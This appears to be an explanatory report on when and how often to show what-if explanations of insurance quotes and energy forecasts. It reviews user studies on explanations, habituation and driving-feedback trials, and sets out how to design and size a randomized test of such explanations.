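Showing explanations only on request favours people who like explanations, though it seems to respect everyone's wishes. In the study by Conati and colleagues, students with a high need for cognition spent more time per hint looking at explanations. The paper also describes two studies by other researchers of a music recommender. The effect of explanations on users' confidence depended on their need for cognition when they had to open the explanations themselves, but not when the explanations were always visible.

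Of the six students who never opened an explanation, some found the hint clear enough without one, and others hadn't wanted the hint. Among the nine non-users in the later study, four saw no need, two didn't want to be distracted, and three hadn't noticed the button, and only those three clearly needed a different design.

The first study gave some reason to think that non-users were missing out. Students with low conscientiousness tended to learn more when they had explanations, while those with high conscientiousness tended to learn less. Bahel and colleagues therefore changed the program so that, for students who scored low on both traits, the first page of the explanation opened automatically next to each hint. If a student closed it within 27 seconds, a message described the benefits of reading on and asked whether they were sure.

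The 20 students who received hints in this version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the 16 students who had only the button (both averages are after some exclusions). Fourteen of the 20 went on to further pages, compared with 3 of the 16. The automatic opening probably caused these differences, because seven of the ten students who saw the "are you sure" message closed the explanation anyway.

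They also learned much more. Students took a test before and after using the program, and the researchers divided each student's improvement by the largest improvement possible. The average was 0.7 with automatic explanations and 0.2 with the button, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. Such a large effect is hard to believe for a window that explains why a hint appeared. In the earlier study, the averages were nearly the same: 0.49 for students who opened explanations and 0.45 for students who had none available. Two of the students who read the most in the button group also learned very little. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more people, but it is too early to expect large gains.

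Students rated the explanations that opened automatically as somewhat more distracting and confusing than the ones behind the button, although the differences weren't significant and the ratings were still favourable. Two students complained that the hints and explanations came up too often. The researchers suggest tracking how long people look at the first page and switching to a button when their attention declines.

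An insurer can't give its customers a personality test before showing them a quote, but it can get much of the benefit of one by opening the what-if explanation automatically the first time and leaving a clearly visible button afterwards. This helps people who would have overlooked the button, and everyone else only has to glance at the explanation once.

### Letting software choose

A system could learn which explanations help each person instead of following a fixed policy. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tried this with a quiz that reveals each question word by word. Players score more by answering early. They always saw an AI's current best guess, and the system could add a list of alternative answers, similar past questions, highlighted words, and advice on whether to answer now or wait. There were 20 possible combinations of these additions, including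 none.

For each question, the system predicted the player's score with each combination, based on the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record. It then chose a combination using a bandit method, which usually picks the most promising option but sometimes tries an uncertain one to learn more.

Selective display led to better scores than showing everything among 20 quiz enthusiasts, and its advantage grew as the game went on. It was only slightly better among 20 crowd-workers. Each group was split across several versions of the game, so few people played each version. The system also chose between kinds of explanation, so this is only partly a study of how often to explain.

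The approach needs a lot of feedback. With the enthusiasts, the system took about 60 questions to settle on a stable preference, and each question produced a score within about a minute. A driver gets one quote a year, and the insurer has to wait another year to find out whether they drove less. At that rate, learning one customer's preferences would take 60 years. The insurer could pool data from many customers, or use clicks as feedback, but clicks measure whether an explanation attracts attention rather than whether it helps. A daily energy app gets more feedback, though a utility would still have to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the weather.

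### What one more showing is worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to read an explanation by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, measuring how often people accepted an AI's wrong answers. When the task was harder, people made more use of explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for doing the task properly also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Some people gave up money for an AI with more understandable explanations.

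Ignoring an explanation can therefore be a sensible choice, and the same reasoning helps to decide whether to show one again. If p is the chance that a message leads the customer to make the change, s is the saving, and c is the cost of reading, then showing the message is worthwhile for the customer if

p × s > c

Suppose acting on the message saves 90 euros and reading it costs 0.30 euros, the value of a minute at 18 euros an hour. Showing it breaks even when p, the probability that a customer acts on it, is 0.30 / 90, or about 0.33%, so it is worth showing if more than one customer in 300 acts on it.

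The first message might have a 5% chance of success because it tells the driver something new. That makes it worth 4.50 euros, or 4.20 after the 0.30 cost of reading it. By the second month, most drivers who were willing to cut their mileage have already decided to. If the chance of success is now 0.2%, a repeat is worth 0.18 euros and still costs 0.30, a loss of 0.12 euros. Eleven monthly repeats reduce the year's net benefit from 4.20 to 2.88 euros. An insurer that measured only the yearly total would conclude that monthly messages work, although all of the net benefit came from the first one.

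These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The burden of the change.** Driving 4,500 km less is not free. If the inconvenience is worth 60 euros to the driver, the real gain is 30 euros and the message needs a 1% chance to break even.
- **People who would have acted anyway.** The 5% should include only drivers who cut their mileage because of the message.
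- **Other benefits.** A driver who notices a wrong braking count has gained something even if they never change how they drive.
- **Attention to later messages.** If the repeats teach one customer in ten to ignore next year's message, they destroy another 42 cents of value.
- **Skipping.** A driver who recognises the message and moves on after five seconds loses only 2.5 cents.

The last point can reverse the result. If a repeat costs 2.5 cents, showing it is worthwhile even when its value is only 18 cents, although someone who skips a message is also less likely to act on it. The cost depends heavily on how the message appears. A line of text that is easy to ignore can stay on the page for a long time, but there should be a better reason to repeat a pop-up that the driver has to close.

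### Getting used to an explanation

The drop from 5% to 0.2% is based on the assumption that people get used to a repeated message (habituation). An eye-tracker recorded something similar in the tutoring study by Bahel and colleagues. Students looked at the explanation's first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it opened, and for 0.8 to 5 seconds the fourth to sixth times.

Parts of the text were the same for every hint, so students may already have known those parts by then. Shorter looks don't have to mean that an explanation has stopped working. A driver, for example, may only need to glance at a familiar message to check that the numbers are still the same. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides the effect of a decision aid into an immediate effect and a habituation effect, which is the difference that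 earlier exposure makes. The habituation effect can be helpful, for instance if people learn when the aid tends to be right and follow it more in those cases.

*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is a better test of repetition. In this field experiment, 71 young adults who used their phones heavily used an app that interrupted them when it classified them as overusing apps they had chosen to limit. They could leave the app they were in or type 12 random digits to continue, and could report whether they agreed with the interruption. Over the four weeks with interruptions, participants received nearly 48,000, or about 24 per person per day.

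The app switched every day between four versions. One interrupted people at random, one used a personal model that never changed, and two used a model that learned from the person's feedback every night. One of these last two also showed a feature-importance explanation, made up of icons for the three kinds of data that had contributed most, such as location or recent app use.

People agreed with the interruptions 54% more often when they saw the icons. They also left the app 11% more often, though this difference narrowly missed significance. But the icons didn't reduce overall phone use. The paper's figures vary slightly from place to place, but in all of them people opened the apps a little less on days without explanations. The difference between the two learning versions was not significant. People seem to have put the phone down when the explanation appeared and picked it up again later.

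With the learning model, people became more willing to leave the app as the weeks passed, which looks encouraging at first. Their willingness rose by 64% with explanations and 19% without. It fell slightly with the unchanging personal model and rose slightly with random interruptions, which one participant found "refreshing" because they were hard to predict.

This is limited evidence about habituation, for two reasons. The learning model's timing improved, which could have hidden any loss of interest in the explanations. The researchers also excluded the beginning of the four weeks, because willingness dropped sharply when a national holiday began. That is reasonable, but habituation is often strongest at the start and would also appear as a drop. Because the versions alternated daily, the experiment also couldn't measure the lasting effect of any single version.

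Participants disagreed about the explanations. The version with icons was the favourite of 45%, and the same version without icons was the favourite of 43%, but more people also ranked the version with icons third. Some said the icons made them reflect. Others found them too vague, and one participant, who already knew about their own overuse, saw no need for a reason. An icon for "location" is much less informative than a sentence with a price in it, so a what-if explanation might do better at first. It might also stop being useful sooner, because a driver who has understood that 4,500 km is worth 90 euros learns nothing more from it.

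### When to show it again

These findings suggest showing a what-if explanation when the offer, the best available change, or the effect of that change is materially different from the last time one was shown, and otherwise keeping it available on request. This rule is an inference from studies of other kinds of explanation and from the break-even calculation, and there doesn't seem to be a direct test of it.

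For the driver with the 840-euro premium, it works like this:

| What has happened | What is different | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| First quote | Everything is new | Shows the explanation |
| Renewal with the same data and tariff | Nothing | Keeps the button |
| The base price has gone from 240 to 300 euros | The premium has risen from 780 to 840 euros | Gives the reason for the rise, then the explanation |
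| The rate has gone from 2 to 3 cents per km and the base price from 300 to 150 euros | The premium is still 840 euros, but 4,500 fewer km now save 135 euros instead of 90 | Shows the explanation |
| The driver has moved to a street with garages for rent | A premium of 720 euros is now within reach | Shows the explanation |
| The driver corrects the mileage from 15,000 to 14,900 km | The premium falls by 2 euros | Keeps the button |

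A system that monitors only the price would miss the change in the fourth row, although driving less has become 50% more valuable. This change matters even more to a driver who is already acting on an earlier explanation. Someone cutting their mileage to reach 750 euros needs to know as soon as a new tariff makes that figure wrong.

A change is material if hearing about it could change someone's mind. If raising the saving from 90 to 110 euros persuades one more driver in a hundred, the message is worth 1.10 euros to the average reader, well above the 0.30 euros that reading it costs in time. If a rise from 90 to 92 euros persuades one more in a thousand, the message is worth 9 cents, which is less than the reading time costs. The insurer could start with a threshold of 20 euros and adjust it once it knows how customers respond.

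The system should compare the current figures with those in the last message the customer saw, not with last month's. If the saving grows by 5 euros a month, the change since the last message reaches the threshold after four months, but the change from one month to the next never does. A message that the customer never opened shouldn't count as shown.

There are good reasons to depart from the rule. An approaching renewal date can justify a reminder even if the numbers haven't changed, because the driver can act again. Legally required notices have their own timing. People also forget messages, or may be too busy to read them when they arrive. One repeat after a few weeks seems reasonable, given that students in the tutoring study still looked at the explanation the third time it appeared, though the hints it explained were not always the same.

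A forecast needs a higher threshold than a quote because it changes even when the customer does nothing. Suppose a household's forecast for next month usually shifts by up to 8 euros from day to day as the weather report changes. With a threshold of 5 euros, the utility would send explanations several times a week, mostly about changes in cloud cover. With a threshold of 20 euros, it would send one only when a cold spell is coming or the heating has been on all night, and could add how much a lower thermostat setting would save.

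## Testing whether the explanations help people understand and act

An insurer that has chosen an explanation and how often to show it still doesn't know whether customers learn anything from the explanation or drive less because of it. Asking them whether it was helpful is the easiest check, but the answers can mislead, because people can rate a useful explanation and an empty one the same, and can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do.

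### Useful and empty explanations with the same ratings

Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it sounds like a reason but contains no information, such as "You pay 840 euros because that is the price under our tariff." *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles to compare placebic explanations with useful ones and with no explanation.

Participants from Mechanical Turk solved up to ten practice chess puzzles about two common tactics, including the fork, where one piece attacks two others at once. After a wrong move, a program recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read a placebic explanation, which gives no real reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group read an explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers call this group's explanations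 "actionable" because people can use the information in later puzzles, but they aren't what-if explanations. Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds). Someone who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds scored 0.129, and someone who needed 48 seconds scored 0.102.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
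|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group. In the survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought the program explained things. A team that relied only on the survey would have had no reason to prefer the actionable explanations to the placebic ones.

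The practice scores would also have misled the team, because the placebic group had the highest average while the program was helping and the lowest after the help was removed. Tests of understanding should therefore come after the explanation is gone from the screen.

The study is weaker evidence that useful explanations are better than none, because the difference in test scores between those two groups wasn't significant. The researchers also excluded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which removed 163 of the 371 test attempts and 27 of the 97 people. The people who had learned least were probably the most likely to be excluded. With only about 30 survey answers per group, a moderate difference in satisfaction could also have gone unnoticed.

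### Feeling that you understand

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested explanations much closer to an insurer's what-if sentence. Their 45 participants, who didn't have diabetes, imagined having it and using an app that advised them on their insulin dose. One group read contrastive rules. For example, the app advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. Another group saw two similar past situations in which different doses had been correct. The third saw only the advice.

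People who read the rules were better than people without explanations at naming the factor that had decided the advice, and they felt they understood the app better. But they weren't significantly better at predicting its advice in new situations. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the app had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

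A second experiment with 45 other people tested whether explanations improve decisions. The app was now right only two thirds of the time, and participants could learn when it made mistakes before choosing doses themselves. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often. Neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions, so at least some of the extra trust was probably misplaced.

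Similarly, a driver who reads a plausible sentence about mileage alongside a quote may be less likely to notice that the insurer has counted too many braking events. An insurer can check this in an online pilot by putting an obvious error into an invented customer's data and comparing how many people spot it with and without the explanation.

Ratings and accuracy also diverged in Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment. Neither computed scores nor people saying they want explanations can reliably replace testing whether the explanations help them understand and act.

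### Mixed results on understanding

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami published one of the first large comparisons that included what-if explanations. More than 200 participants saw examples of how a system behaved. All but a control group also got explanations, which, depending on the group, covered why the system had done something, why it had not done something else, how to get a particular result, or what it would do if the inputs were different. Everyone then took a test of how well they understood the system.

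People who were told why the system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not done something else understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. According to Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, only the "why" group did consistently better than the control group across several measures. This may be because a "why" explanation gives people the rule the system just applied, while a single what-if statement gives them only one more case to work it out from.

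Kuhl and colleagues' own results were more favourable to counterfactuals. Their paper introduced the game in which players feed plants to a pack of aliens. It compared players who regularly saw a better choice with players who saw only their own past choices. In the first experiment, which analysed 39 players, the pack's growth depended on three of the five plants. Players shown counterfactuals built up larger packs, while everyone in the control group finished with two aliens, the smallest possible number. In the second experiment, with 43 players, only two plants mattered. Some of the control group made progress, but players shown counterfactuals were still clearly ahead from the fifth of the 12 rounds.

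The players also had to say which plants mattered and which didn't:

| Correct answers out of 5 | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harder game: plants that mattered | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Harder game: plants that didn't matter | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Easier game: plants that mattered | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Easier game: plants that didn't matter | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In the easier game, players with counterfactuals did better but didn't know more about the plants. A player can copy a suggested mixture in the next round without understanding why it works, just as a driver can cut 4,500 km without knowing the price of a kilometre. That is fine if the insurer only wants to help people save money, but a good result in the game is not enough evidence that people can judge their own plans.

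The task therefore explains some of the disagreement between studies. In the insulin experiment, people had to predict advice in new situations, while in the alien game they were rewarded for reaching a goal, which upward counterfactuals help with most directly. The form of a question can also matter. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people were less accurate when coming up with a change than when predicting a result from the inputs.

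How much an explanation helps also depends on how familiar people are with the situation. In the insulin task, people without explanations already named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The situations were probably intuitive enough that an explanation had little to add. In the alien task, people didn't know beforehand what aliens eat, so they could learn much more from each suggestion. Car insurance is somewhere in between. Most drivers can guess that a higher mileage costs more, but not that 1,000 km costs 20 euros, so a test that only asks which inputs raise the price would probably show no benefit from the explanation.

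The conclusions of these studies also depend on the control group. In the alien game, players without counterfactuals had less information, so a list of successful mixtures might have helped them as much as counterfactuals would have. In the chess study, useful explanations did significantly better than empty ones, but not significantly better than no explanations.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because many studies are too small. Delaney and colleagues describe an image-recognition experiment with 26 participants. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with another kind of explanation and 71.1% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Another experiment divided 20 experts among ten conditions, with only two people in each.

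### Do people change what they do?

The best evidence on behaviour comes from programmes that monitor how people drive. The studies below tested feedback, rewards or both, but not what-if statements. They can show how much drivers will change their behaviour, but not whether a statement such as "with 4,500 fewer km you would pay 750 euros" would persuade them to.

*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on 1,449 drivers in a trial that imitated an American insurance programme. An app recorded their driving for six weeks before the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. For the next 12 weeks, drivers in three of the groups received weekly text messages with safety scores and tips, and could earn up to $100 depending on how safely they drove. One of these groups got feedback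 on all areas of their driving at once, one got a weekly goal for their weakest area, and one chose their own goals. The control group got no feedback and no reward for safe driving.

All three groups with feedback improved by similar amounts. Compared with the control group, they spent 11% to 13% less time speeding and braked hard 16% to 21% less often, but they used their phones just as much. Most of the improvement lasted through the six weeks after the messages and rewards stopped, although some of the differences were no longer significant.

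This is strong evidence that the programme worked, but it doesn't show whether the messages or the money caused the improvement, since the control group had neither. Goals came closest to a what-if explanation. A driver might be told to aim for a braking score of at least 66, but not how much more they would earn by reaching it.

Adding that figure might not have helped. The payments work out to roughly one dollar per point of the overall score, which averaged four areas and included the six weeks before the trial. Raising the braking score by five points for all 12 weeks would have earned a driver about $1.15. A what-if sentence stating that amount could have made the goal less attractive, and insurers that offer small discounts may have the same problem.

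The trial also illustrates the risk of relying on self-reports. About half of the control group agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although their average safety score stayed at about 76 out of 100. Drivers who chose their own goals drove more safely than the control group but were slightly less likely to recommend the programme.

The insurer's suggestion that the driver with the 840-euro quote cut hard braking from 8 events per 1,000 km to 2 would require a much larger reduction than the average driver in the trial achieved. Braking hard 16% to 21% less often, as in the trial, would bring this driver down to between 6.3 and 6.7 events and save 19 to 25 euros. Mileage may be even harder to reduce. Ebert and colleagues cite earlier research on insurance customers in which hard braking improved but mileage did not.

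### Feedback without money

*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025) studied drivers who received feedback but no reward. Telematics means recording driving data with a device in the car or a phone. The researchers had up to 35 weeks of data on 498 new customers of a European insurer, whose app scored every trip and marked mistakes on a map. Most customers looked at the app mainly in the first few weeks and rarely for more than a few minutes a week.

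Of the 212 drivers with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 improved over time, but this count is probably too high. The researchers counted a trend as real if its p-value was 0.20 or less, so up to about 21 drivers would have seemed to improve by chance alone.

Drivers with very low scores at the start improved most often, while those with very high scores tended to get worse. The researchers point out that good drivers have less room for improvement. But they grouped drivers by their first-week score, and someone who happens to have a bad first week will usually do better later, whether or not they read feedback. Without a control group, the study can't separate this effect from learning.

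The paper also reviews a 2011 field experiment by Bolderdijk and colleagues that did use money. Young drivers could earn a discount for keeping to the speed limit, and a website showed how large it would be. They sped slightly less, but only while the discount was available. In Ebert and colleagues' trial, where participants received reminders and tips for 12 weeks, the improvement lasted. It is unclear whether those messages explain the difference, because the two experiments also differed in country, age group and reward.

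Showing drivers their reward during the trip seems to improve their driving, at least in a simulator. *In-car usage-based insurance feedback strategies* tested this with 30 young, inexperienced drivers, who each completed six drives with a display of their driving behaviour, the speed limit and the reward they had earned so far. The reward appeared in euros, as credits or as a percentage of the maximum. Compared with driving without the insurance scheme, every version improved driving by a similar amount, though a study of 30 people could have missed small differences between versions. The running total showed drivers the effect of what they had just done, whereas a what-if explanation would tell them the effect of a change they haven't made yet.

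Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm* describes a much larger British trial, in which 5,000 motor insurance customers took part over six months. Some received short personal messages about their recent driving, written by a generative AI system, and the others received standard telematics feedback. The measures included driving behaviour and personality traits, but Kinnear gives no results. Even a clear advantage for the AI messages would not answer the question about what-if statements, unless some messages stated what a change would be worth and the researchers analysed those messages separately.

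### A test with five groups

An insurer could answer the question itself by randomly assigning customers to different explanations when it sends their renewal quotes:

| Group | Explanation | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: "Your premium is 840 euros." | – |
| 2 | Feature importance: "Mileage adds 300 euros, hard braking 120 and street parking 120." | With the quote |
| 3 | The same | With the quote and then monthly |
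| 4 | What-if: "With 4,500 fewer km a year you would pay 750 euros." | With the quote |
| 5 | The same | With the quote and then monthly |

Comparing groups 2 and 4 shows whether naming a change does more than listing the inputs, which a comparison with group 1 alone can't show. If there are enough customers, a sixth group with an empty explanation would show how much of any effect comes from just receiving a message. The insurer should assign households to groups instead of individual drivers, because couples will probably compare letters. Customers in every group must still get any explanation the law entitles them to.

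The system should work out and store a what-if change for every customer, including those in groups 1 to 3, who don't see one. The insurer can then use the same measure in every group by counting how many people made the change worked out for them, whether or not they saw it.

| Measure | How to collect it | What to watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Ask what the premium would be with 12,000 km, and count answers within 10 euros of 780 | Ask after the explanation has gone, and only ask a separate sample |
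| Action taken | Odometer readings, braking data or a garage contract | A lower mileage on the form may only be a lower estimate |
| Result obtained | The premium at the next renewal, calculated with the old tariff | Also check whether customers got the price the explanation stated |
| Dismissals | Customers who close the message at once or switch it off | Count customers, since monthly messages give people more chances to close one |
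| Complaints | Complaints about the price or the messages | Very rare, so a test of this size will miss most differences |

The prediction question needs a separate sample because it is itself a what-if question. Asking everyone to work out the price of driving 3,000 km less could prompt people in group 1 to think about the change the insurer is testing. The question is fair to both kinds of explanation because a careful reader of either can work out that a kilometre costs 2 cents. A question about braking would favour the importance list, since the sentence about mileage doesn't mention braking.

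### How many customers it takes

Suppose that 5% of customers would make the change without an explanation, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a rise to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none (two-sided significance), and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (power). The number of customers in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

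where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 is the value from the normal distribution for 5% two-sided significance, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With the insurer's figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The five groups together need about 11,000 customers. With only 200 per group, the insurer would expect 10 people to act without an explanation and 14 with one, and would have about a 13% chance of getting a significant result. Failing to find an effect would therefore be very weak evidence that the explanations don't work.

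The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small effects take many more customers to detect. Finding a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 customers per group. The test also needs more people if some will leave before it ends. If a fifth of customers switch insurers during the year, the insurer has to start with 2,750 per group to finish with 2,200. It should also check whether more people left some groups than others.

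The calculation covers one comparison, but five groups can be paired in ten ways. If the insurer makes all ten comparisons and reports whichever looks best, it will probably find a difference by chance. It should choose the important comparisons beforehand and use a stricter threshold for each. Ebert and colleagues planned their sample for five comparisons at 1% significance. The same threshold would raise the insurer's required sample to about 3,300 per group.

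Complaints are rare, so a change in their rate is hard to detect. If 2 in 1,000 customers normally complain and an explanation doubles that rate, the insurer would see about four complaints in one group and nine in another. It would need about 11,700 customers per group to detect the difference reliably. With fewer customers, it will learn more from reading the complaints than from counting them.

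### Analysing the result

The insurer should compare the groups using everyone it assigned to them, including people who never opened the message, because people who open a message about saving money may already be planning to drive less. In Ebert and colleagues' trial, drivers who looked at their weekly progress page more often improved more. The page may have helped them, or motivated drivers may have been more interested in it. The researchers therefore based their main results on all the drivers they had assigned.

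A statistically significant difference can still be too small to justify an explanation. If 2 more customers in 100 save 90 euros each, the explanation is worth 1.80 euros per customer, before counting the inconvenience of driving less. That is well above 0.30 euros, the value of the time it takes to read it once. Reading all eleven further monthly messages would take another 3.30 euros' worth of time, so the share of customers who save would have to be about 3.7 percentage points higher in group 5 than in group 4 to justify them. If it is only one point higher, the insurer should show the explanation with the quote and leave out the monthly messages, even if customers say they like them.
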